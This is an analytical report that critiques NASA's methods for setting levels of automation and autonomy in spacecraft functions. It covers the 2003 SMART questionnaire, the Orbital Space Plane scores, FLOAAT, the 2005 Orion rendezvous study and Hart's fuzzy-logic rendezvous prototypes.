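Proud and colleagues modelled their method on the way test pilots rate aircraft. A pilot's opinion can decide whether a new aircraft is viable, and the aviation community wanted some rationale behind that opinion. The standard method comes from Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*. After flying a defined task, the pilot works through up to three yes-or-no questions:

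1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, it gets a 10, the worst rating.
2. Can the pilot perform adequately with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it is, the rating is 1, 2 or 3.

The pilot then picks the number whose description fits best. A "no" to the first question determines the rating, even if the cockpit is pleasant to use. NASA's questionnaire seems mostly to add the answers together, so a familiar display could offset a high chance of unforeseen situations. The caps and the lower-of-two rule make it somewhat stricter, because low cost cannot make up for a lack of trust.

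Cooper and Harper based their scale on words and treated the number as shorthand. They accepted that the scale was ordinal, so a 6 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily by as much as a 5 is worse than a 4. They warned engineers against relying on arithmetic that assumes equal steps, and thought ratings finer than half a point were hardly ever justified. The 2003 tool does that kind of arithmetic on answers such as "medium-high" and reports the result to two decimal places. The decimals are useful for breaking ties in a ranking, but the answers aren't that precise.

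A more basic difference is that pilots rate something they have flown, whereas NASA's experts were often judging software that nobody had written. They had to predict its cost, its quality and how people would react to it. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) advises test teams to have pilots rate only what they flew, because ratings vary much more when pilots extrapolate. Experts answering a questionnaire during the design phase cannot follow that advice. They can only reduce the guesswork by answering again once there is a prototype.

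### Who answers, and how carefully

Proud and colleagues knew that an expert's biases and technical background could affect the result. They intended designers, programmers and operators all to contribute, but for SMART the development team answered the questions itself. According to the note on familiarity, the designer should judge how natural the output will feel to its users. A trust limit set this way is a prediction of how much other people will trust the software, made by someone with a stake in it. Bailey and colleagues recommend testing with pilots who represent those who will fly the vehicle.

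The first remedy that Proud and colleagues propose is to average several people's results. They consider the right mix of backgrounds more important than the number of people, and suggest that the tool might weight answers by the respondent's background. Bailey and colleagues likewise found that adding raters is not always worthwhile. They cite a 1963 experiment by Kidd and Bull in which a few pilots who spent longer on their evaluations gave the same central ratings as a larger group who made shorter ones. The larger group's comments were less consistent and less useful.

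Averaging can also hide a disagreement that designers need to know about. In one flight programme that Bailey and colleagues describe, some aircraft configurations performed as desired but rolled so abruptly that pilots had to handle them gently. Some pilots rated these configurations 4 and others 7, depending on whether they thought the fault warranted improvement or required it. An average of 5.5 would have represented neither opinion. The pilots' comments explained the split, which supports the NASA team's further proposal to put a space for comments beside each question.

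Proud and colleagues also wanted questions to state any length of time or milestone explicitly, and every subjective question to have at least a reference point. Without one, two experts could agree about a function and still mark different columns. The history of the pilots' scale suggests that a well-designed form is not enough. Cooper and Harper's rating card had definitions on the back, but Bailey and colleagues report that this side has been lost over the years. They advise having the same engineers brief every pilot on the definitions before a test.

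The questionnaire is also long. The team assessed 137 functions, and if all the forms were as long as the one for decide functions, a person rating every function would have to give about 4,500 answers. Proud and colleagues call this tiresome and ask for a form that people can complete quickly and easily. They also propose a statistical check to find questions that do not work, and an administrative team to manage the questions and results.

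Their list doesn't include asking the same expert to rate the same function twice. Bailey and colleagues recommend repeating 10 to 20 per cent of pilot evaluations, without telling the pilot which ones, to test for consistency. Repeating some of the NASA questionnaire's ratings would have taken little effort and would have shown whether the small gap between 6.87 and 7.13 was larger than one expert's day-to-day variation.

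FLOAAT kept the expert survey and added a review by specialists. After engineers wrote the recommended levels into the requirements, specialists in the relevant area checked that each level was appropriate. Hart also found that the survey didn't cover some decisions' dependence on input that only a person can supply, such as a flight controller's feeling for how well the navigation has been working lately. He recommended that future versions treat the need for such input as a possible limit on automation.

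## What did the tool recommend for the Orbital Space Plane?

The SMART team rated 137 functions of the Orbital Space Plane and published the scores with the 2003 paper. Of these functions, 55 are performed before launch, 23 during ascent, 33 in orbit and 26 during entry, which runs from planning the return through landing. The recommended levels range from 2.88, for diagnosing the effect of a degraded system in orbit, to 6.87, for commanding the burns that put the vehicle into orbit. The recommended level is at least 4 but below 6 for 98 functions. Another 16 functions are at 6 or above, and 11 of those are performed during ascent.

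The experts were rating software for a vehicle whose shape had not been decided. Ford's *Orbital Space Plane (OSP) Program at Lockheed Martin* describes winged craft, lifting bodies and capsules that his company had compared that year, while two other contractors worked on rival designs. Ford also warned that software development depends heavily on understanding how the other subsystems work. One entry function calculates the area in which the vehicle could still land. That area is large for a winged craft and small for a capsule, so the kind of vehicle an expert had in mind could have affected the answers about difficulty and cost.

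Ford reports that in July 2003 NASA also moved the target date for a rescue vehicle from 2010 to 2008. Several of the tool's questions are about whether designers and programmers can meet their deadlines, so the same function could have scored lower after the change. Proud and colleagues do not say which date the experts had in mind.

### Escaping from the launch pad

A launch-pad escape system carries the crew away from a rocket that is about to explode. NASA's *Pad Abort Demonstrator To Test Crew Escape Technologies* (2003) describes a full-scale test vehicle planned for the Orbital Space Plane programme. Four engines would lift it to about 7,000 feet, a small parachute would steady it, and a large one would open at 4,000 feet. It was the first launch-pad escape system NASA had developed since Apollo, according to NASA's *Engine, parachute tests pave way for launch escape* (2003), so the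 experts had no recent example to compare it with.

The SMART team divided the abort into four functions, one of each type.

| Function | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Recommended level | What the nearest levels mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor (observe) | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 | The computer displays all the data and highlights what is relevant |
| Evaluate (orient) | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 | The computer interprets the data; a person shadows it (5) or sees all the results (6) |
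| Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 | The computer ranks the options and gives reasons, with a full list (5) or a short one (6) |
| Execute (act) | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 | The computer acts without waiting, and informs a person always (6) or only if the context requires it (7) |

With this design, the computer would start the escape without approval and without allowing time for a veto. That seems right for an emergency this fast. Orion's escape system can activate within milliseconds, according to NASA's *Ensuring Astronaut Safety*, and even a short veto period would lose most of that speed. The questionnaire's notes also support automating the decision, because it is critical to crew safety and must be made repeatedly for as long as the vehicle is on the pad.

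A level of 4.00 for monitoring need not slow anything down, because the computer already gathers the data and can pass them straight to the evaluation software. People see every reading on their screens, but they would mostly be learning what had already happened. At level 5 of the orient scale, a person shadows the computer's interpretation, which nobody can do in milliseconds.

An override after the engines had fired would not return the crew to the pad. The recommendations therefore give the computer the most freedom at the step people are least able to undo, so the computer's evaluation has to be right the first time. The team rated each function separately, and its method has no step for checking that the four recommended levels work together. The closest it comes is a question about whether other functions require a high level of automation in the one being rated. That question is in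 the cost/benefit half of the method, so it could not raise the level for monitoring, where trust set the lower limit.

Among the propellant functions for ascent, determining how much propellant there is scored 4.00, predicting its use 5.12, allocating it 4.09 and carrying out the allocation 6.00. The computer would carry out the allocation by itself, but a person would also rank the options first. One reason for caution, based on a note in the questionnaire, is that it would probably take a long time to correctly design how different phases of the flight negotiate for propellant.

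### Why the ascent scored highest

Proud and colleagues concluded from the scores that ascent functions tend to be more automated than those in other phases, and that decide functions tend to be the least automated part of each phase. They published no averages, so the ones below were calculated for this report from their list of recommended levels.

| Phase | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act | All functions |
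| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prelaunch | 4.00 | 5.27 | 4.88 | 5.51 | 4.80 |
| Ascent | 4.00 | 5.73 | 5.67 | 5.91 | 5.53 |
| Orbit | 4.00 | 4.51 | 3.97 | None rated | 4.24 |
| Entry | 3.96 | 4.75 | 4.12 | 4.92 | 4.45 |

The averages support the conclusion about ascent, which has the highest average for orient, decide and act functions taken separately. Only the observe averages do not distinguish it from other phases. The last column also supports the conclusion, but it is the weakest evidence because it mixes four scales whose numbers are not equivalent and because the phases contain different proportions of each function type.

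The team attributed the result to the lack of time during ascent. Two act functions in the ascent allow a rough test of that explanation. The tool recommended level 6.25 for time-critical SMART commands and 5.00 for command decisions that are not time-critical. The two functions have nearly the same trust limits (6.25 and 6.04), but their cost/benefit limits are 6.63 and 5.00. If the questions had equal weights, as the scores suggest, the question about available time could account for only half a level of that difference, so the experts must also have answered other questions differently, perhaps those on usefulness or the crew's safety.

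The tool recommended that the computer start the burns into orbit itself, but starting the burn that brings the vehicle home scored 4.63, a level at which people would first have time to veto it. A crew can usually wait another orbit before coming home, but missing a burn into orbit may leave the vehicle too low to stay up.

Time pressure explains the scores for entry less well. According to the questionnaire's notes, both ascent and entry may require decisions within milliseconds, yet the entry functions have a lower average than the prelaunch functions. This may be partly because many entry functions involve planning the return, which can begin well before the burn. But optimising the trajectory during the descent itself scored only 3.00.

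The notes suggest another reason for the high prelaunch scores. The Orbital Space Plane would fly the same mission repeatedly with small changes, so automating the design work would help before every launch, even when people had plenty of time to do it.

Proud and colleagues also describe the exercise as a test of the tool, in which "expected results were found". This is weak evidence that the recommendations were right, because the team that expected the ascent to score highest had also written the questions and answered them. The result mainly shows that the form reproduced the team's own judgement.

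### Were decisions the least automated?

The conclusion about decide functions is only partly right. They average lower than orient and act functions in every phase that has them, though only 0.06 lower than orient functions during ascent. Observe functions average lower still in three of the four phases, but in orbit they average 0.03 higher than decide functions.

These comparisons also mix different scales. The prelaunch decide functions average 4.88 and the orient functions 5.27, but at level 5 of the decide scale the computer does all the ranking, while at level 5 of the orient scale a person still shadows the computer's interpretation. The lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the decisions are less automated in practice.

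The team explained this by saying that people had always made most of the decisions in NASA's crewed missions, so automating them required the largest leap in trust. The scores support this for 20 of the 39 decide functions, where trust was the lower limit. Cost/benefit was the lower limit for the other 19, including 11 of the 12 in orbit, where the decide functions scored lowest.

One of those 11 resolves conflicts between the planned trajectory and the attitude timeline, a schedule of which way the spacecraft should point. The Station's controllers do similar work when they reconcile their separate plans. The function's cost/benefit limit of 3.38, the lowest for any decide function, is below its trust limit of 4.40, so greater trust would not have changed the recommendation. According to the notes, there may be a lot of time for some attitude decisions, and programming the timeline for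 every contingency would be difficult.

Where trust did limit the autonomy recommended for decisions, the recommendation may partly have reflected existing practice. The trust questions consider how far computers already perform a function, so NASA's habit of leaving decisions to people would have lowered the trust limits. Existing practice is a reasonable basis for predicting how much people will trust new software, but it is poor evidence of how well the software would decide.

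### Twenty-nine identical scores

Of the 30 observe functions, 29 have a trust limit of 4.00. The exception, which monitors the trajectory during the burn that brings the vehicle home, has a limit of 3.78. Experts are very unlikely to have had exactly the same confidence in software that checks a landing site's status and software that watches for an explosion on the pad. Their answers about costs and benefits varied much more, giving limits from 4.63 to 7.38.

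A cap is the most likely explanation, given the spacing of the other scores. Almost all the other trust limits rise in steps of about 0.10, and 4.00 falls between the steps at 3.99 and 4.09. Thirteen orient functions score 6.00, the ceiling of that scale, which also falls between two steps. The override question could produce both ceilings, because people would need to see all the data or results before overruling the computer.

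The scoring baseline could also be responsible. Proud and colleagues say that each function type had its own baseline, and the one for observing may have ended at 4. That baseline probably did not compress the whole range, because the one lower score, 3.78, fits the same steps as the scores for other types. The paper does not explain the pattern.

Three entry functions have trust limits of 3.00, which also falls between steps. They evaluate the priorities for leaving orbit, choose a target for the early part of the descent, and optimise the descent trajectory. They may have failed the question on determinism, since some optimisation programs return different answers from the same inputs. If so, a rule about unpredictable software would explain why optimising the descent scored low despite the time pressure.

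A monitoring function capped at 4.00 might have scored 4.09 without the cap, or close to 8, so the cap hides what the experts thought. The low observe scores would then reflect a rule about what people must be able to see, and Proud and colleagues would have had good reason to leave them out when they compared decisions with other work. Without the observe scores, the phases stay in the same order, with averages of 5.76 for ascent, 5.16 for prelaunch, 4.57 for entry and 4.28 for orbit.

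### Where more automation would have to come from

Because the lower limit sets the recommendation, the list also indicates what designers would have to improve before they could automate a function further.

| Phase | Trust lower | Cost/benefit lower | Equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prelaunch | 39 | 15 | 1 |
| Ascent | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Orbit | 9 | 23 | 1 |
| Entry | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 85 | 50 | 2 |

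The total seems to support Hart's view that trust is usually the obstacle, but it includes 38 scores that look like the result of a cap. Trust is the lower limit for all 30 observe functions, and 29 of those scores look capped. The other nine are for six orient functions held at 6.00 and the three entry functions held at 3.00. Without these 38, trust is the lower limit for 47 functions and cost/benefit for 50. Test projects and user education could help with the 47. For most of the 38, NASA would have to give up the right to override the computer, or at least stop requiring that people see everything.

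Hart based his statement on a 2005 study of rendezvous and docking, which take place in orbit. In the 2003 list, orbit is the phase where cost/benefit was most often the lower limit. The two studies used different functions and different versions of the tool, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that designers should rate their own functions before assuming that trust is the obstacle.

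During the ascent, the money would mostly be best spent on demonstrations and training. In orbit, it would go towards cheaper software or functions that do more for the rest of the system. For evaluating the risk of a collision with debris, for example, the trust limit is 5.74 and the cost/benefit limit is 4.00. People would trust the computer to interpret the risk, but the cost/benefit limit justifies paying only for software that calculates the risk and leaves the interpretation to them.

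Some costs would be difficult to reduce. Reshaping a trajectory before launch because it offers too few ways to abort has a cost/benefit limit of 3.88 and a trust limit of 4.91. The notes cite trajectory shaping as an example of software that needs extensive verification, because there are infinitely many possible answers and scenarios.

Raising one limit may also increase the recommended level only slightly, because the other limit then applies. For executing a pad abort, lowering the cost could raise the recommendation only from 6.63 to 6.76. The two limits are within half a level of each other for 48 of the 137 functions, and because the scores were uncalibrated, it is uncertain which limit is lower for any of the 48. The contrast between orbit and ascent is more robust. If every cost/benefit limit were half a level higher, cost/benefit would still be the lower limit for 15 functions in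 orbit and only one in the ascent.

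## How was the choice between ground and spacecraft added?

The 137 scores from 2003 show how much of each function a computer should perform, but not where that computer should be. "The human" in the scales could be an astronaut or a flight controller in Houston, and the computer could be on board or in Mission Control. The questionnaire didn't separate the two places either. One question asks whether a human has ever performed the function alone during a flight, and according to the note beside it, either the crew or ground operators count. The question on code size lists three existing programs for comparison, including the Abort Region Determinator, which ran on the ground, and the Shuttle's onboard flight software.

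A single rating could therefore describe very different designs. At level 4 of the act scale, the computer goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a preset time. One minute might be plenty for an astronaut at the controls. But a signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to reach Earth, so a controller in Houston would learn about the action only after the computer had carried it out.

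Proud and colleagues planned to add questions about dividing work between the ground and the spacecraft, and about sustaining engineering, which means maintaining software after delivery. They had found the cost of that maintenance hard to estimate, even roughly, because people's experience with software varied so much.

### A second scale

FLOAAT added the choice between ground and spacecraft by rating each function for autonomy as well as automation. Version 4.0, which Hart describes in his thesis, has an eight-level scale for automation and a five-level scale for autonomy. The autonomy scale runs from level 1, where the ground has complete authority over the function, to level 5, where the spacecraft does. Both scales have separate versions for observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

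Experts again answer a survey about each function. Some answers count towards more or less automation, and others towards more or less autonomy. The tool converts the answers into a level on each scale. A designer can choose from 40 pairs of levels for each function, compared with eight levels in the 2003 tool.

The autonomy scale counts the crew as part of the spacecraft. An astronaut and an onboard computer therefore contribute equally to autonomy, although they are at opposite ends of the automation scale. Take the decision to break off an approach to the Station, with all the authority in one place and either a person or a computer doing all the work:

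| Who decides to break off the approach | Autonomy | Automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flight controller in Houston, with no help from a computer | 1 | 1 |
| An astronaut at the window, with no help from a computer or the ground | 5 | 1 |
| Software in Houston, which commands the spacecraft with nobody checking | 1 | 8 |
| The spacecraft's own computer, with nobody checking | 5 | 8 |

Under the Shuttle's flight rules, authority moved from the ground to the spacecraft within a single rendezvous. The Shuttle used the ground's solution for every burn until a corrective burn in the last hours before docking. For that burn and the one that started the final approach, the ground and the Shuttle each calculated a solution, and the Shuttle's took priority. Computers did the calculations in both places, so the Shuttle's autonomy could increase without any change in automation.

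Until the burn that started the final approach, the rules required the ground to calculate the manoeuvre for breaking off the rendezvous. For a short time, Houston was therefore still calculating the escape manoeuvre when the Shuttle already had priority in calculating how to continue. A single autonomy level for the whole rendezvous would not have shown this split.

A robotic probe has no crew, so anything it does without the ground's help is automated, which makes a single scale for onboard work more practical. GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems* describes one from the European space standards. At its level E1, ground control executes the mission and the spacecraft has only limited capabilities of its own. GMV warns, however, that improving the whole system also requires a ground segment with enough ability to work by itself. In NASA's terms, such ground work is automation without autonomy,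 as in the third row of the table, and a scale for onboard work alone would not measure it.

NASA's documents did not always separate autonomy from automation. A set of definitions from its exploration requirements, published by SpaceRef, defines autonomous operations as independent of mission control, whether a computer does everything or the crew gives some of the commands. But it classes any autonomous operation that needs no crew as automated, so it assumes that "autonomous operations" in the requirements involve a crew. An empty spacecraft that docked without help from Earth would then count as automated, and a reader could miss that it was also independent of the ground. The same document defines automation as control with no human interaction, which excludes intermediate levels. Rating each function with two numbers avoids both problems.

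### Where the two levels affect each other

Although the scales measure different things, designers can't always choose the two levels separately. For example, NASA required the Crew Exploration Vehicle (CEV), which became Orion, to dock with the Station with nobody aboard, return safely without communicating with the ground, and operate with only one crew member.

A spacecraft that loses communication needs high autonomy, but a large enough crew could in principle do much of the work by hand. A lone astronaut needs help from either a computer or Houston. If the radio also fails, only the onboard computer can help, so the design needs both high autonomy and high automation. Hart expected small crews to create this need across future missions, with onboard automation providing much of the increase in autonomy.

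This example also shows a limit of assigning each function one pair of levels. While the radio works, Houston might calculate a return burn and the astronaut might only check it, but if the radio failed, the function would have to move to the other end of the autonomy scale. The requirement would need to specify the level for each case and when to switch, much as the Shuttle's engine controllers needed a rule for when to block automatic shutdowns.

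The autonomy scale also received less testing than the automation scale. Hart's prototypes covered only the division of work between human and computer. He considered the division between ground and spacecraft important but difficult to prototype before NASA had a more detailed design for ground control and for the spacecraft's computers and displays. However, designers who wanted to use the scale needed the autonomy levels to produce that design.

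### The 2005 rendezvous study

Johnson Space Center coordinated a pilot study of FLOAAT in 2005, while NASA was writing the early requirements for Orion. The study aimed to evaluate the method by using it to write the programme's second-tier requirements for rendezvous, proximity operations and docking. Rendezvous brings one spacecraft to another in orbit. For the Shuttle, proximity operations began when the two spacecraft were less than 1,000 feet apart and their relative speed was below one foot per second in each direction.

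Rendezvous was a demanding part of the flight to choose, because all of Orion's planned missions depended on its success and NASA wanted the spacecraft to be able to do it automatically. Hart considered the size of the change from the Shuttle a risk to Orion's development.

The study's first useful product was a set of reference levels, which rated how automated and autonomous each function already was on Shuttle and Station missions. Each rating came with a written account of current practice that explained why the engineers had chosen it. They also recorded the levels that Orion's preliminary requirements called for. Hart calls both sets "reference levels", but only the first describes what crews and controllers were already doing.

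With the survey result as well, a designer had three levels to compare:

- The reference level shows where current practice stands, so the gap between it and the recommendation gives a first idea of how much has to change.
- If the preliminary requirements call for more automation than the survey recommends, NASA may be asking for something that people would not trust or that would not repay its cost.
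- If they call for less, NASA may be leaving useful work to people that a computer could do.

The 2003 results had none of these comparisons, so a moderate-looking recommendation of 4 on the eight-level scale for deciding could have meant anything from no change to a complete reversal of who led the work.

For almost every rendezvous function, FLOAAT recommended more automation than the Shuttle had. Two of the requirements covered whether to change the trajectory and which abort plan to use. On the Shuttle, flight controllers made both decisions with a computer as a tool, which is level 2 of the decide scale. FLOAAT skipped level 3, where the person's ranking takes priority over the computer's, and recommended level 4, where the computer's takes priority. Hart later prototyped one narrower decision from each requirement.

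The Shuttle's reference levels partly reflect the budget cuts and slow computers of the 1970s, so a large gap between the reference and recommended levels may reflect the old design more than the difficulty of the new one. Engineers set the reference levels by matching current practice to the scale's descriptions, whereas the recommended levels came from adding up survey answers. If the survey tended to score a level too high, every gap would be a level too large.

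### Naming who decides

By the end of the study, the team had 21 requirements that specified who had authority to make decisions. The original wording often did not specify this. In one requirement that Hart quotes, "the CEV Systems shall decide whether to continue on the current trajectory plan" or modify it during rendezvous. The abort requirement likewise assigned the choice of plan to "the CEV Systems."

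An astronaut could satisfy the trajectory requirement with pencil and paper, and so could a computer operating without the astronaut's input. The wording suggests high autonomy because the decision is made aboard the vehicle, but it doesn't specify a level of automation or whether flight controllers may overrule the result.

To rewrite a requirement, the engineers set the original text beside the definitions of the levels that FLOAAT had recommended, then wrote the division of authority into the requirement. Three possible versions of the trajectory requirement, which are illustrations and not NASA's wording, show how both scales affect the result.

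| Autonomy | Automation | Possible wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | The crew shall rank the trajectory options, using the onboard computer's predictions. |
| 5 | 4 | The crew and the onboard computer shall both rank the trajectory options. The computer's ranking shall take priority. |
| 1 | 4 | Flight controllers and the software in Mission Control shall both rank the trajectory options. The software's ranking shall take priority. |

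The last two versions have the same automation level but would require different spacecraft. One needs trajectory software on board and a display for the crew, while the other needs a reliable radio link. Hart's description of what level 4 should provide for these functions shows how easily this distinction is lost. He wanted the computer's result to take priority while a "crew/flight controller" could override it, but he didn't specify there whether that person would be on the spacecraft or on the ground.

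The rewritten requirement is also easier to test. An engineer can give the crew and the computer different information, wait until their rankings disagree, and see whose ranking the spacecraft uses. This test couldn't show whether a spacecraft met the original requirement, because either outcome would count as a decision by "the CEV Systems".

None of these versions covers carrying out a trajectory change. The study had a separate requirement for that, which needed its own level to specify whether the computer had to wait for approval.

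When specialists reviewed the levels at the end, they also checked that each requirement still met the intent of the original. The third version in the table would probably fail that check, because it has Houston make a decision that the original gave to the vehicle.

### Proposed for Orion

The study recommended FLOAAT as the method for developing and analysing Orion's automation and autonomy requirements. The team had also found and made improvements to the tool. This shows that engineers could use FLOAAT to produce clear requirements on a real programme. It is much weaker evidence that the levels were right, because the 21 requirements could be clear and still assign work to the wrong party.

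The evaluation wasn't independent either. Hart and Proud, two of the tool's three original designers, wrote the study's final report, dated August 2005, with another engineer, Joshua Hardy. Hart and Proud presented FLOAAT at an aerospace conference in Arlington, Virginia, the following month.

NASA issued an architecture requirements document in December 2006 for Constellation, the programme that included Orion. Hart cites it as requiring the spacecraft to rendezvous and dock automatically. In May 2007 he still described FLOAAT as a method "proposed" as a standard for the programme, and wrote that NASA had not formally established how the crew and the onboard computers would divide the work.

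No evidence has emerged that NASA later made FLOAAT mandatory. The 21 requirements could still have influenced Orion, but Hart does not show that they appear in the programme's own documents.

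## Were the recommended levels right when engineers built them?

Hart tested FLOAAT's recommendations by writing software for two rendezvous decisions. FLOAAT had recommended raising both from level 2 of the decide scale to level 4, where the computer's ranking takes priority over the person's. Only one of the two prototypes reached level 4, but Hart still concluded that the recommended level was "accurate".

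### Turning flight rules into software

Hart could choose from almost every rendezvous function in the 2005 study. He looked for decisions that the flight rules and handbooks already spelled out, that existing trajectory programs could supply with data, and that Shuttle rendezvous experts wanted to automate. He also looked for an available artificial intelligence technique that seemed likely to work, and he went back and forth between functions and techniques until he found a match. This was a sensible way to get a working prototype out of a master's project, but it produced a poor sample for testing FLOAAT, because it would have screened out any function that the tool recommended for level 4 but nobody knew how to automate.

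Flight rules were a good source because most of the rendezvous rules concern decisions about burns. Some translate directly into checks a program can run. For example, before the burn that started the final approach, the Shuttle needed working hand controllers and two working inertial measurement units, which sense the vehicle's motion.

Other guidance is vaguer. The flight controllers' handbook suggests that it may be prudent to postpone the final approach if the trajectory is "just slightly outside limits", and to consider skipping a later correction if it would be "small". An ordinary if-then statement needs an exact number for "slightly", so two positions a metre apart could lead to opposite decisions.

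Hart considered neural networks, which learn from examples. Other engineers had trained one to call off a Mars landing, and it failed to recognise cases unlike those in its training. He settled on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In his second prototype, a spacecraft exactly on the edge of its permitted area is about 0.6 "poor" and 0.25 "fair", on scales from 0 to 1. One rule links a poor position to a severe problem, and another a fair position to a moderate one. The program applies both rules in proportion to how true each description is, and combines the results into a severity of 7.4 out of 10.

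Flight controllers can read rules like these and update them when procedures change. But each extra input multiplies the number of rules, so Hart thought the technique suited single functions better than a whole rendezvous.

### How long a burn can wait

The first prototype dealt with a burn that the Shuttle made about 40 nautical miles from the Station to catch up at the right rate. A fault on either vehicle could delay the burn, so controllers worked out in advance how late the crew could still perform it. A late burn put the Shuttle on a different path, which took propellant to correct. The Shuttle also had to stay at least 4 nautical miles from the Station until the final approach.

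The crew could perform a late burn in two ways:

- In an inertial delay, they kept the Shuttle pointing in the originally planned direction relative to the stars. The local directions of "forward" and "down" turn by 4 degrees a minute as the vehicles circle the Earth, so the burn pushed in a slightly different direction from the one intended.
- In a local-frame delay, they turned the Shuttle so that the burn stayed aligned with those local directions.

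The inertial method was easier for the crew. Controllers preferred it unless the local-frame method allowed about two more minutes or saved significant propellant.

On Shuttle missions, a controller ran a trajectory program for delays of one, two and three minutes, looked at the plotted paths and passed on an approximate answer. The prototype searches more finely. It tries a delay, measures how far the resulting path is from the 4-mile limit, and adjusts the delay. A 30-second inertial delay left 2.7 miles to spare, so the delay could be longer. A 180-second delay overshot the limit by 4.8 miles, enough to take the Shuttle past the Station. The fuzzy rules make large adjustments when the path is far from the limit and small ones when it is close. The search ends when the next adjustment would be less than two seconds and the path does not cross the limit.

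Hart ran the prototype on the rendezvous plan for STS-110, a Shuttle flight to the Station in April 2002. He then repeated the calculation for 100 trajectories with random errors in the starting position and speed.

| | Inertial delay | Local-frame delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest delay on the planned trajectory | 109 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Extra velocity change needed | 10.7 feet per second | 9.6 feet per second |
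| Steps in the search | 5 | 3 |
| Computing time | 5.4 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Longest delay across the 100 varied trajectories | 88 to 128 seconds | 46 to 70 seconds |
| A controller's answer by hand | Slightly under 2 minutes | Slightly over 1 minute |

A controller typically needed at least a few minutes for this analysis. Hart calls the prototype's results consistent with the hand calculation. That is fair for the delays, but the hand calculation's propellant figures were about 2 feet per second higher for each method, and he does not explain the difference.

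All 200 delays from the varied trajectories met the 4-mile limit. But the variations were small, with a standard deviation of 100 metres in position and 0.1 metres per second in velocity. Real missions could perform this burn as much as 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) from the usual position, so the trials show only that the program tolerates small errors around one plan. Hart recommended testing the other starting positions.

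Another part of the program recommends one of the two methods on a scale from -1 (a firm preference for the inertial delay) to +1 (a firm preference for the local-frame delay). On the planned trajectory it gave -0.33. Hart describes this as a strong recommendation, although it is only a third of the way from 0 to -1. Controllers would need to agree on what the number meant before using it to judge how far to rely on the program.

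The program also recommended the inertial delay for all 100 varied trajectories. This was correct each time, because the inertial method always allowed the longer delay at a similar cost. But a program that could only recommend the inertial delay would have done equally well, because the trials never included the harder cases, where a controller should depart from the usual preference.

Hart judged that this prototype reached level 4 because it supplied a default recommendation, along with the delays, costs and plots a controller would need to check it. But he had built only the computer's part of level 4. No controller worked alongside the program in the trials, so nobody had to deal with the conflicting rankings that distinguish level 4 from level 3.

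### Whether to postpone the final approach

The second prototype was for a decision with more at stake. The burn that starts the final approach puts the Shuttle on a path that nearly intercepts the Station, so an error can endanger both crews. If the Shuttle is going to be in the wrong place when the burn is due, controllers can postpone it and have the crew fly a loop that returns the Shuttle to the same position relative to the Station.

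Hart's program combines three inputs into a severity of up to 10, and a high severity is a reason to postpone. The first input is the Shuttle's predicted position relative to an ellipse that should contain nearly all normal variation. The second is its position relative to a boundary set by lighting. A later correction burn has to take place no more than 3 minutes before or 7 minutes after its planned time, or the crew will have poor light for the rest of the approach. The third is the quality of the navigation, which a flight controller scores from 0 to 5.

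The controller's navigation score strongly affects the severity rating. With a score of 5, a position well inside both boundaries has a severity of 1 or 2. The lowest possible severity is about 5 with a score of 4, and about 8 with a score of 1. With a score of 0, every position has a severity of 10. A controller who lowers the score from 5 to 4 therefore changes the assessment of a well-placed Shuttle from minor to moderate, even though its predicted position is the same.

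Hart found no practical way for the computer to produce this score. Controllers base it on how well the navigation has performed recently and on events, such as a burn or a water dump, that the navigation solution does not yet reflect. People also have to weigh the output, because a crew busy with an equipment failure may not have time for a correction burn unless the position error is very severe.

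He therefore rated the whole function at level 2, the same level as on the Shuttle. Only the step that compared the position with the two boundaries reached level 4.

Even that part needed more work. A flight controller's feedback suggested that controllers used wider boundaries in practice than the program did, and sometimes accepted a position outside the ellipse without correcting it. But the program gave the maximum severity to some positions inside both boundaries. If its ranking had taken priority, it could have recommended postponing approaches that controllers considered acceptable.

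This is a general difficulty with basing automation on flight rules. Here the written boundaries were rules of thumb, and experienced people knew how much room they left. Software written from the documents reproduces the boundaries without that knowledge. The controllers could also have been too relaxed. Hart proposed running many randomly varied simulations to find where the boundaries should be, which would help settle the question.

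He had required only that the prototype's output match the intent of his own fuzzy rules. The severities he assigned to the two boundaries (7.4 for the ellipse and 6.6 for the lighting) were assumptions, so meeting that standard shows that he programmed the rules as he intended, but not that the severities are right.

### Feasible is not the same as best

Hart's verdict on FLOAAT varies across his thesis. He calls the recommended level "reasonably accurate" in the abstract and "accurate" in the conclusions, but in the results chapter he writes that the second prototype "does not successfully implement" it. One success and one partial failure do not support "accurate", and even "reasonably accurate" seems generous for a sample of two.

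Both functions Hart prototyped were also decide functions with a recommended level of 4, so the prototypes provide no evidence about the other three scales. FLOAAT had rated broader requirements than the ones he built. The first prototype came from a requirement to choose an abort plan, and he counted a late burn as a kind of abort. Calculating how late a burn can be is a much more limited task than choosing how to abandon a rendezvous, so success at level 4 for the calculation is weak evidence that level 4 is right for the choice.

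The more basic problem is that a working prototype shows that a level is feasible, not that it is the best one. Flight controllers could use the burn-delay program in several ways without much change to the code:

| Decide level | How controllers would use the program |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | As a tool while they do the ranking |
| 3 | As a second opinion, with their own ranking taking priority |
| 4 | As the ranking that takes priority over their own |
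| 5 | As the only ranking, with all the results and reasons on display |

The program's speed and accuracy would be much the same at all four levels. The levels would differ in how often the team made a mistake, how quickly it agreed on an answer, and how much work the controller still had to do. Hart measured none of these. He thought the function could probably run at a higher level than 4, which suggests that feasibility was not what made level 4 appropriate.

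Hart stopped at level 4 because users would need time to trust the program and because it might give bad answers in situations nobody had foreseen. These are good reasons, but the 2003 questionnaire already asked about both trust and unforeseen situations, so he was largely repeating the reasoning built into the tool. He reported the second prototype's shortcomings openly and still concluded that FLOAAT's recommendation was accurate. Someone who had not helped to design FLOAAT might have counted those shortcomings against the recommendation.

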